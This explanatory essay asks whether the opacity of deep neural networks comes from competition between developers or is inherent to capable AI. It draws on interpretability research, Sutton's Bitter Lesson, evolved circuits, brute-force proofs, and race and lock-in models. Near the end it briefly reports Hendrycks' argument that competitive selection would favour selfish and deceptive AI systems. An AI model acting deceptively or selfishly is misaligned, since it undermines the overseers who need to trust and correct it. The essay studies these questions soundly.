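# Is opaque deep learning a product of competition, or would any developer of advanced AI end up with it?

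## What opacity is, and what competition could have to do with it

An AI system is opaque when experts can inspect every part of it but still cannot say why it produces its outputs. The most capable AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are opaque in this sense. They are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are set by an automatic procedure rather than written by a person, and an engineer can read all of them without learning why the system gave one answer and not another.

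Researchers disagree about where this opacity comes from. The tasks advanced AI has to do may require it, in which case anyone who builds such AI will end up with a system people can't read. Or it may result from competition, because firms, states and research groups adopted whichever method improved fastest and put less money and talent into slower methods that people could read. If competition is the cause, people could in principle restrain it to make room for AI that is both powerful and understandable, but that wouldn't work if the tasks themselves require opacity.

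### How a network comes by its rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, commonly one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

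To train the network, a developer collects examples together with the outputs they ought to have, and defines a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from those targets. A procedure known as gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w, the computer works out the slope of the loss L, meaning how fast L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a little way in the opposite direction:

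new w = w − (step size) × ∂L/∂w

The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and computes w × x. Suppose the only training example pairs the input 2 with the target 6, and the loss is the squared error. At w = 1 the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope there is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w towards 3, so training produces a model that multiplies by about three, though nobody programmed that rule.

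A language model is trained the same way on text. The input is a passage, the target is the word (strictly, the word fragment) that came next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. Training adjusts billions of weights at each step, over a very large number of small batches of text. People choose the arrangement of the layers, the data, the loss and the step size, but they do not write the rules that end up in the weights. An ordinary loss measures only errors, so it gives the same score to weights that a person could follow and weights that no one could, if they predict equally well. A developer who wants legibility has to add a term to the loss or restrict the network's form, and much of the dispute is about what the developer gives up by doing so.

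A person can also set the weights by hand if they already know which function the network should compute. The university course chapter *Breaking Through* does this for "exclusive or", the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. According to the chapter, people could design networks this way in 1969, although no broadly effective way of training such networks existed. But nobody can write down the function that leads from an arbitrary question to a good reply, so developers use gradient descent to search for the weights.

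### Ten visible numbers

One network in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is small enough to read in full. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a non-profit research group, and AlgZoo is its collection of tiny networks for testing methods of interpretation. This network takes in two numbers, one after the other. It has two hidden neurons, a and b, which start at zero and update together at each step, with x standing for the incoming number:

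new a = max(0, −a + b + x)

new b = max(0, a − b − x)

After the second number, the first position gets a score of a − b and the second gets b − a. The network's answer is the position with the higher score. The whole system has only ten weights, each +1 or −1, but what it does is not obvious. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, a becomes 3 and then 2, while b stays at 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the answer is the first position. If the inputs are 5 and then 3, the answer is the second position.

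A little algebra gives the reason. After the network reads the first number, a − b equals that number, whatever its sign. The second step therefore sets a to max(0, x₂ − x₁) and b to max(0, x₁ − x₂), so the two scores are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂, and the network finds the smaller number. All ten weights were visible from the start, but it took separate work to explain why the network behaves as it does.

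That work quickly becomes hard as networks grow. ARC's researchers arrived at these tidy weights by studying a trained network of the same size, which is wrong about once in 13,000 cases, and they could derive that error rate from its weights. They think they more or less understand a trained network with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers. They don't yet understand one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten. They have traced five of its sixteen hidden neurons (one holds, roughly, the largest positive number so far, excluding the latest), and most of the other eleven have denser connections.

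ARC sets a high bar for full understanding, though. The explanation has to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights and leave no more coincidence unexplained than training introduced. Someone content with a rough description might say that the 432-parameter network is already half understood, so the result does not show that a few hundred weights are enough for opacity in the everyday sense. Another of ARC's results is more useful for judging what developers give up to make a network legible. Its researchers also built a network by hand for the ten-number task. It uses 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time, against 95.3% for the trained network with 16. The legible network therefore needed six more neurons and lost no accuracy, but its builders knew beforehand how to find the second-largest number.

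A network can be opaque in two ways. It is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot in general say why a given input leads to a given output, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. Even simple software can be opaque in one way but not the other. A naive Bayes spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in normal mail, then combines the resulting probabilities. It is not training-opaque, because anyone can trace each of its numbers back to a count, however many words it covers. But its classification of a very long message may rest on thousands of small considerations on either side, which no one can hold in mind. A neural network with two weights can be training-opaque instead. Its outputs are easy to follow, but the values of its weights may depend on a random starting point and on the order in which the examples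 arrived, which developers often do not record.

The spam filter suggests that size alone can make a model inference-opaque, whatever method produced it. Each word in the filter counts separately, so an inspector could go through them one at a time. This is much less true of a neural network, where the effect of one weight depends on many others. But even with the filter, the inspector would finish with a very long list, which is not what most people mean by a reason. If size causes the opacity, replacing neural networks will help only where the replacement needs fewer parts, or has parts that people can group into larger ones. The argument over competition is mostly about inference-opacity.

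### Secrecy, skill and scale

People also call AI systems opaque for reasons that have nothing to do with their mathematics. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarises three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 analysis of machine-learning algorithms. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is the scale and form of the model, because optimisation over very many dimensions does not match how humans reason.

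COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because of secrecy. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that it is a fairly simple statistical model, which any reviewer with statistical training could assess if the vendor gave them access. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it, with written warnings, although the court could not check the method. Ordering disclosure would solve most of that problem, and teaching people to read code, or hiring someone who can, would address technical illiteracy. Neither disclosure nor expertise removes opacity of scale and form. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people who are competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because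 it has too many weights and connections to go through.

*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* makes the same distinction and adds that this last source of opacity is inherent to machine learning. Its example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose developers could not explain its moves against human champions. The example shows that one very strong system was opaque, but not that every system of that strength has to be. Calling this source inherent assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

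Competition easily explains secrecy. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, counts the loss of a company's competitive edge among the standard objections to full transparency, and *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* attributes the poor transparency of large language models to economic and strategic interests as well as to technical complexity. Someone who says that competition made AI opaque may mean only that it made companies secretive, and would have a good case. But if a company published its model's weights, data and code, still nobody would understand how the model works. Developers have released the weights of many language models, and outsiders who download them face the same billions of numbers as the people who trained them. The question left to argue is whether competition also explains opacity of scale and form.

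### Interpretable, explained, verifiable

A developer might want several different things in place of an opaque model, and writers often treat them as the same. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model rejects an applicant.

A model that is interpretable by design has a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules. The model decides by applying those rules, so a loan officer can trace a refusal to, say, two missed payments and an income below some threshold. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. It might list the missed payments as the most important factor, but that could be wrong. Besold and Uckelman describe a popular technique of this kind, which extracts a small decision tree from a neural network as a readable stand-in. The tree only approximates the network, and making it easier to read usually makes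 it less faithful. De Laat wants algorithmic decisions to become more understandable and would accept either approach, but a bank that uses post-hoc explanations is still running the opaque model.

A model is verifiable when a mathematical proof or a mechanical check can establish that it meets a stated specification, whether or not anyone understands its internals. The bank might obtain a proof that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. The proof would hold for every applicant but would not explain why the bank refused this one. A readable model can also be wrong, since a loan officer can understand a bad rule as easily as a good one. ARC is looking for algorithms that estimate a network's behaviour by deduction from its weights. This is close to verification, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for it.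 A developer without rivals might therefore spend its spare time on proofs and leave the internals as unreadable as before.

### What a developer without rivals would build

Competition also takes several forms. Firms compete for customers and investors. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the international report of that name, describes companies trading off speed to market against thorough safety testing, and making a model legible would presumably also delay its release. States compete for military and economic security, and a government would feel that pressure even if it owned every laboratory in the country. Researchers compete for grants, posts and recognition, largely through benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a dataset and a score for ranking methods.

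Abolishing markets would remove only the competition between firms. A nationalised laboratory would still compete with foreign ones, and its scientists would still want to publish first. So a university or ministry's choice of neural networks is weak evidence that rivalry played no part. Competitive selection is the process by which rivalry spreads the methods that win and drives out the rest. It doesn't require anybody to decide against legibility, only that the groups with faster methods get the next round of funding.

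The question is then whether, with today's knowledge and hardware, a developer that loses nothing to others by being slower would choose another method, and how much capability it would give up by doing so. Such a developer may still want a cure for a disease as badly as any firm wants revenue. If an opaque network is the only way to get one, it will build the network, and competition will not be the cause. But if it would rather wait five years for a system it can understand, and rivals are the only reason real developers don't wait, competition matters a great deal.

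Holding knowledge and hardware fixed makes the question tractable, but it leaves out how competition shaped them. Today's knowledge and chips came partly out of decades of rivalry, and much of both suits neural networks. A developer starting today without rivals could reasonably choose an opaque method because the readable ones have received so little work, and a less competitive history might have left it with better options. Finding that it would choose neural networks now therefore wouldn't rule out an earlier role for competition.

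Much also depends on how strong interpretable methods already are. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* notes that they are generally thought to be less powerful, and cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as a dissenter. There are three main views. The first is that capable AI is opaque whoever builds it, because the tasks are too intricate for rules that people can follow and because general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge, as Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. The second is that competition selected an opaque method, and that developers under less pressure to be first could have worked on a slower one that people can read. The third is that interpretable models can match opaque ones, at least on many of the tasks that matter, so developers who choose opacity often gain nothing by it.

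## The view that capable AI is opaque whoever builds it

People who hold this view think a developer without rivals would also end up with an opaque system, though perhaps some years later than competing developers would. They often start from Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His essay doesn't discuss opacity, so they also have to argue that whatever the most successful methods find will be too complicated to read.

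### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that recurs in one field after another over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at once and satisfies them. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge hinders further progress. Then a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton thinks two kinds of method can make use of almost unlimited computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

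His first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game's structure, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive, deep search through possible moves. The researchers who had favored human knowledge objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton judges all of that effort irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. The winning Go programs also learned to estimate the value of a position by playing against themselves. Sutton describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

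Sutton's explanation rests on the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A typical research project is too short to benefit much, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve results before it ends. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys less than three times as much computation after three years, but about a thousand times as much after twenty. Sutton argues that time spent adding human knowledge is time not spent on methods that use more computation, though researchers could in principle pursue both. He adds that human knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

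He also writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. He concludes that developers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods that can discover such things.

Most of this concerns where a program's knowledge should come from, and people can sometimes read what a program has discovered for itself. ARC's researchers could work out the error rate of a tiny trained network from its weights, although nobody had written its rule. The chess example is even evidence against the view that capable AI must be opaque. As Sutton notes, learning played little part in the 1997 program. Its makers wrote the search and chose which features of a position counted in its favour, so they could look up the line of play behind a move and see how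 the program had scored the position at the end of that line. Nobody could go through all the positions it had rejected, but it was much easier to follow than a neural network.

The claim about minds bears more directly on opacity, since nobody could hold endless knowledge in their head. But Sutton's historical examples show which methods won, not how complicated the knowledge in the winning systems had to be. Even if the world is endlessly complex, a particular task may require only a small part of that complexity.

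A patient developer faces the same price of computation as a hurried one. If Sutton is right, its hand-built system will level off, while a general method will achieve more each year for the same money. This is a serious problem for the view that patience alone would have kept AI readable. However, Sutton ranks methods by how effective they are, and a developer without rivals has much less need for the most effective one. It could stop where the readable method levels off, if that was good enough for its purposes. It might also have to wait longer for cheap computation, if competition between chipmakers helped to bring the price down.

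### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people cite the essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton is less sure. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agrees that these models are a way of using massive computation, but says they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

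Patel suggests combining the two, so that a system starts as a language model and then learns from experience. Sutton answers that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculates that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

If Sutton is right, the bitter lesson did not make language models inevitable. But the learner he has in mind would also be hard for people to read. It would keep changing its weights for as long as it was in use, so inspectors would never have a finished network to study. It would also learn less from human writing, so it might contain fewer concepts that they would recognise. One of his examples is AlphaZero, which surpassed the Go program AlphaGo without using human knowledge of the game.

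Sutton now also limits the lesson itself, calling it an empirical observation about seventy years of history that doesn't have to apply to the next seventy. Rivalry was present throughout those years, so we can't tell from the record alone which methods would have become dominant without it.

### Whether knowledge of the world compresses

The argument for opacity would be stronger if someone could show that what a capable system knows can't be condensed. Computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, might help show this. Astronomers can use a formula to find where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through the years between. A process is computationally irreducible when it has no such shortcut, so the only way to get the result is to carry out every step.

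One of Wolfram's standard examples is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes by a fixed rule known as Rule 30:

new cell = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. From a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cell's values begin 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue in a sequence that looks random. Wolfram thinks the process is irreducible, although the rule fits on one line.

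In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram connects this to neural networks. He builds very simple systems that can still learn, and concludes that machine learning and biological evolution are both fundamentally tied to computational irreducibility. According to his publisher's summary, machine learning relies on the natural complexity of what programs can do rather than on carefully engineered structure. On this view, training selects complicated behaviour that happens to give the right answers. If so, nobody should expect to be able to break the trained system into meaningful parts.

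But irreducibility is not quite the same as opacity. Anyone can explain why a given cell in Rule 30 is 1 by tracing it back through the rows above. The explanation is long, and a shorter one may not exist, but every step is clear. With a neural network, people also can't explain what the steps mean.

Results about complexity also tend to cover the worst case. A proof that no method can explain every possible program would still leave plenty of programs that people can explain, and a developer needs only one of these that does the job. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. No known method solves every case quickly, yet people solve many practically important problems by translating them into SAT, especially when checking hardware designs (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016, *Solving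 and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*).

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that human limits restrict how fully AI can be explained. Too much information overwhelms the reader, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. The training data is no easier to take in. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

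But an explanation can leave things out and still work. Sarkar notes that physicists can model much of how fluids behave with equations that ignore the particles, and that individual weights may likewise be the wrong level at which to explain a network. Researchers have to examine large networks to find out whether they have a better level, because the number of weights can't tell them. They have found some readable circuits in trained networks.

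### What powerful search produces

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attribute opacity to the way AI is made. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes modern AI as grown instead of crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but not the system it produces. This is a fair description of gradient descent. It supports the view that capable AI is opaque whoever builds it only if other powerful search methods also produce unreadable results, and some of the best evidence that they do comes from searches that involved no neural network.

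In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a chip with a ten-by-ten block of reconfigurable cells, whose settings filled 1,800 bits. The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. Thompson started with fifty random configurations. A computer tried each one on the real chip, scored it, and made the next fifty by combining and mutating the better ones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the circuit appeared to work perfectly when he checked it on an oscilloscope.

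Thompson's evolved circuit used only 32 cells and had no clock. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson froze them. He explains that human designers have to divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels to work out what the design will do. Evolution can skip these steps because it only tests what each circuit does.

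Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, then tried to find out how the circuit worked. Its output depended on how long each pulse of the input had lasted, but they could detect no activity inside it during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. They could explain how most of the circuit turned a slight initial difference into a clean output, but not what caused the difference. They did establish that each pulse resets the circuit to a fixed state, so it is very unlikely to go wrong after a long period of normal operation. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that later analysis also often failed to explain circuits that Bird and Layzell evolved.

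However, Thompson had deliberately left out the restrictions that keep circuits readable, and his scoring didn't reward legibility. He says the task would have been trivially easy with a clock or a few outside components. He thinks it reasonable to claim that his circuit takes up significantly less silicon than a human design would, but he showed that it worked perfectly only across a temperature range of about ten degrees. A firm that makes chips by the million might want the smaller, unreadable design, while someone in no hurry to cut costs could use the larger one and know how it worked.

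A mathematical proof from 2016 is a harder case, because nobody knows whether a readable alternative exists. Heule and colleagues proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour, and that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, too many for any computer to try. The researchers turned the question into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, divided it into a million cases and solved these on 800 processor cores in about two days.

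The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Its authors say that proofs of this sort look to a human like "a giant heap of random information". A person can follow the last step, though. Every successful colouring up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour, and 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be either colour. But the enormous search is the only known reason why those four numbers are always coloured this way.

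A computer can check every step, so readers don't have to take the result on trust. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check with a program that its authors had formally verified. The check took 2,608 days of processor time and confirmed all the cases. A developer who wanted only certainty could settle for a proof like this.

In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Heule says he has concluded that machines need to reason in a completely different way from humans, and the magazine reports his view that understanding is overrated in mathematics. In *The Science of Brute Force*, he and Kullmann welcome proofs beyond human understanding. Neither researcher has a product to sell, so commercial pressure is not the only reason people accept unreadable results.

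Extra work can at least make such results smaller. In *Brute trust*, Heule (2018) describes a graph, a network of points and lines, which shows that the plane needs at least five colours if points exactly one unit apart must always differ in colour. He used proof-checking tools to cut the graph to 553 points. He admits that people would still find it hard to comprehend, but calls the reduction a step towards understanding. According to the 2016 paper, it is an open question whether the Pythagorean proof has a short human version, and one may not exist.

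Evolution produced the human brain through a long search, and neuroscientists can't read a person's reasons off the neurons. As Sarkar observes, people can't fully inspect their own minds either. They get by with brief explanations that suit the occasion, such as a cancelled bus when they are late for work. Brains show that general intelligence can be opaque without any company having built it. But natural selection is also a competition, and it never favored animals for having brains that others could read. So we can't tell from brains whether intelligence has to be opaque or whether competition made it so.

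### Large systems written by hand

Abandoning search would not guarantee a readable system either. From 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, an expert system, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. People had written XCON's knowledge as if-then rules, which grew to number in the thousands. Applying one rule could change the facts that others depended on, and engineers found it hard to foresee what a new rule would do. They later reorganised the program under a stricter method so they could maintain it.

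Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the general point in his 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He argues that a linear model with a vast number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, though people often call linear models, rule lists and decision trees interpretable as a class. The spam filter with thousands of word counts is an example. If advanced AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge, people won't be able to take it all in at once, even in a readable format.

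Unlike a neural network, XCON still had rules that its maintainers could read. When it chose the wrong cable, they could find the rules that had applied and correct them. Nobody understands the whole of a large operating system, but programmers can usually trace a fault because its designers divided it into parts with limited connections, much as Thompson says human designers must. Size therefore makes a system harder to follow, but how much harder depends on how the system is organised. Lipton's argument is a reason not to expect a large rule-based system to be transparent, but it does not show that such a system would be as opaque as a neural network that did the same job.

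### How much deep learning's victories prove

Sutton's argument depends on a record of victories, and the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche has questioned what those victories mean. In 2018, he distinguished between modelling a situation and fitting a function to it. If a lever rests on top of a balloon, a program can learn from enough examples how high the lever rises for each amount of air, without modelling the balloon. But it can't predict what would happen if somebody pinched the balloon, whereas a program with a model of the mechanism could.

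Darwiche was surprised, like many others, that fitting functions worked so well for recognising objects and speech. He concluded that this success reveals more about the tasks than about neural networks or intelligence. Some abilities that seemed to need reasoning turn out to match functions simple enough to learn from data. He also thought that researchers had lowered their standards for success. Early work on machine translation aimed at comprehension, partly because governments wanted it for intelligence gathering, where a mistake could cause a political crisis. Someone reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist. The older, model-based approach was therefore designed for a harder task than the one on which function fitting outperformed it.

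This part of Darwiche's case is out of date, because opaque systems now do far more than perceive. He wrote before large language models, and compared what neural networks could do to the abilities of animals. By 2025 Patel could point to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton, who has little enthusiasm for them, admitted that their skill with language had surprised him. But Darwiche's caution about the inference still holds, because a network that does a task well shows only that an opaque method is sufficient for it. Showing that opacity is necessary would take evidence that readable methods fail even after comparable effort.

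Darwiche doubted that they get such effort. He described research communities as "bullied by success". In the late 1980s, methods based on probability solved commonsense reasoning problems that researchers had failed to solve with logic for more than a decade, and departments famous for symbolic logic soon offered hardly any courses in it. When researchers later needed logic to extend the probabilistic methods, few people still had the skill. He blamed no one in particular. An academic who follows the successful method to win a grant, publish a paper or attract a student is acting sensibly, but when everyone does so the alternatives stop improving.

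## The view that competition selected an opaque method

People who hold this view accept that neural networks beat the alternatives, but they think competition rewarded speed at the expense of building systems that people can understand. A simple example with invented numbers shows how competition can change what a sensible developer builds.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose an AI system is worth 100 to its developer if it works safely, and nothing otherwise. An opaque design works safely 80% of the time. A legible design does so 95% of the time, because its builders can find more of its faults before release, but it takes longer to develop, and the delay lowers its expected value by 10. These figures are illustrative.

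A developer with no rivals builds the legible design, because its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85, compared with 0.80 × 100 = 80 for the opaque one.

Now add a rival with the same two options. If the developers choose different designs, the faster design takes the whole prize and the other developer gets nothing. If they choose the same design, they split its expected value. One developer's expected return is then:

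| | Rival builds opaque | Rival builds legible |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds opaque | 40 | 80 |
| Developer builds legible | 0 | 42.5 |

The opaque design gives each developer a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both build it and get 40 each. They would have got 42.5 each if both had built the legible design. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers lose only 2.5 each, but the chance of failure rises from 5% to 20%, and other people may suffer most of the harm. They reach this outcome even though neither wants opacity or misunderstands the situation. An agreement to build legibly would help only if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

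This would happen even if the faster developer took only 54% of the market and left 46% to the slower one. Against a legible rival, a developer would earn 43.2 with the opaque design and 42.5 with the legible one. Against an opaque rival, it would earn 40 with the opaque design and 39.1 with the legible one. A small advantage is enough because the two designs are almost equally valuable. If the legible design were much better, the faster developer would need a bigger advantage.

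If the delay lowers the legible design's value by more than 15, that design is worth less than 80 even to a developer with no rivals, which will then build the opaque one too. If the delay lowers it by 30, for instance, the developer chooses between 80 for the opaque design and 65 for the legible one. Competition changes the choice only when the delay removes less value than the extra safety adds. The view therefore depends on how much value the delay removes, which the example doesn't establish.

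The lone developer's choice also depends on who suffers when a system fails. It prefers the legible design because it would bear the full loss of 100. If a failure hurt other people and the developer had little to lose, it might not accept a delay to protect them, even without a rival.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more detailed model of a race in their 2016 paper *Racing to the precipice*, where teams can move faster by skimping on safety. They found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to one another, or when they have better information about each other's progress.

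### How an early lead can become permanent

Developers also choose methods repeatedly, and earlier choices affect later ones. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models this for technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them. For example, users gain experience, which makers use to improve the design.

Suppose developers choose one after another between two methods, A and B. A gives its first user a benefit of 10, and the benefit rises by 1 with each use. B starts at 8 but rises by 3 with each use. The first developer chooses A. The second can get 11 from A or 8 from B, so it also chooses A, and the gap grows with each later choice. Each developer chooses the method that gives the most at the time, but the eleventh gets only 20 from A, when it would have gotten 38 from B if everyone had used B from the start.

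A single developer that made all these choices and knew the figures would start with B. It would lose 2 on the first use but be ahead overall by the fourth. This is a good reason to think that a developer without rivals might choose differently, because it would receive the later benefits of its early loss. In practice, though, nobody knows how quickly an untried method will improve.

Arthur's main model adds chance by having adopters arrive in random order, half of them preferring A and half preferring B. Suppose the preference is worth 10 and each adoption adds 2 to a method's value. An adopter who prefers A will then choose B once B is more than five adoptions ahead, and vice versa. Eventually, a run of adopters of one type takes one method past that point, and everyone chooses it from then on. Even someone who knew all the preferences could not predict the winner without knowing the order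 of arrival.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) adds that expectations can make lock-in worse. Developers who expect everyone else to use neural networks have another reason to use them too.

However, Arthur's model leaves out strategic rivalry. The technologies are open to everyone, and nobody owns or promotes them. They compete only in the sense that someone who adopts one doesn't adopt the other. So lock-in could also happen among research groups that shared everything and weren't trying to beat each other. Evidence of lock-in in AI would therefore not by itself show that rivalry caused it. But Arthur also assumes that adopters can't wait for a method to improve, because their old equipment has worn out. In AI, rivalry may be the reason developers can't wait.

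### The light-water reactor

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) illustrates this theory with the history of nuclear power. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Others use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine graphite with a gas. According to Cowan, light water dominates the market although people consider it inferior to other technologies.

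No reactor design was clearly the cheapest in early estimates. In a 1954 summary, the estimated cost of a kilowatt-hour was 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) for one light-water design, 6.8 for another, 6.5 for a fast breeder reactor and 10.3 for a design using sodium and graphite. Its author warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of uncertainty.

By then the US Navy was working intensively on light water reactors for submarines. By the end of 1960 it had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric used the technology for civilian power stations, which they offered at fixed prices, absorbing any unforeseen costs. Experience made later plants cheaper. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of future ones by 12%, and the second cut it by another 4%. American subsidies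 in Europe covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. By the time other designs were ready, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up.

Buyers also relied on expected improvements. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was supposed to produce 926.

Competition for customers was only part of this history. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) says that federal policy directed the development of commercial nuclear power, partly to keep America technologically competitive. The Navy's rivals were military rather than commercial. If AI followed the same pattern, an opaque method could have spread from tasks where nobody minded opacity to tasks where people did.

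It is less clear whether light water was a mistake. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor, and nobody can observe that. He reports that heavy-water reactors performed better on average than light-water ones, but notes that his figures don't account for differences in regulation. Light water looks much better when he compares average performance country by country, though still not as good as heavy water.

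### Why rivals neglect the alternatives

Other economic models do include rivalry among researchers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) review several of them in *A narrowing of AI research?*, then present their own evidence that AI research has become less varied.

In a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers can improve the dominant technology or work on an alternative. They have strong incentives to improve the dominant one, even when society would benefit from having both, because an alternative may become valuable only years later, when somebody else may have improved on it and taken the profit. Someone who makes legible models slightly better today could lose the profit in the same way if users won't want them until another researcher has improved them further.

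In Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus's 2017 model of research in which discoveries build on one another, competing firms race for whatever pays soonest and neglect lines of work with larger long-term benefits. A firm can leave an easy discovery for later only if it has no rivals who might take it first. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani reached a related result in 2016, in which too many researchers crowd into the areas that seem most rewarding.

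These models explain how competition could leave a good alternative undeveloped, but they don't show that legible AI is such an alternative. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* acknowledges that concentrating on deep learning might be efficient because it keeps researchers out of dead ends. The essay calls this view probably too optimistic, but says that more evidence is needed.

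Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks competition between AI developers resembles natural selection. In his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that natural selection can occur wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Developers try many designs, reuse parts of old systems in new ones, and copy what succeeds. Hendrycks mainly worries that selection will favour selfish and deceptive AI systems, but it would also favour opaque systems if they worked sooner than transparent ones.

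But competition favours whatever customers and funders reward. If hospitals refused to buy models they couldn't inspect, firms that made inspectable models would grow. Competition therefore selects opaque models only if inspectable ones cost more or perform worse, and too few buyers will accept that.

Researchers also need a way to decide which method is winning. Dotan and Milli (2019) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that when a type of model becomes popular, it changes how people judge the others. One model may be more accurate with a thousand examples and another with a million, so which one is judged better can depend on the test. Deep learning usually needs a lot of data and computation, so it does best in tests that provide both.

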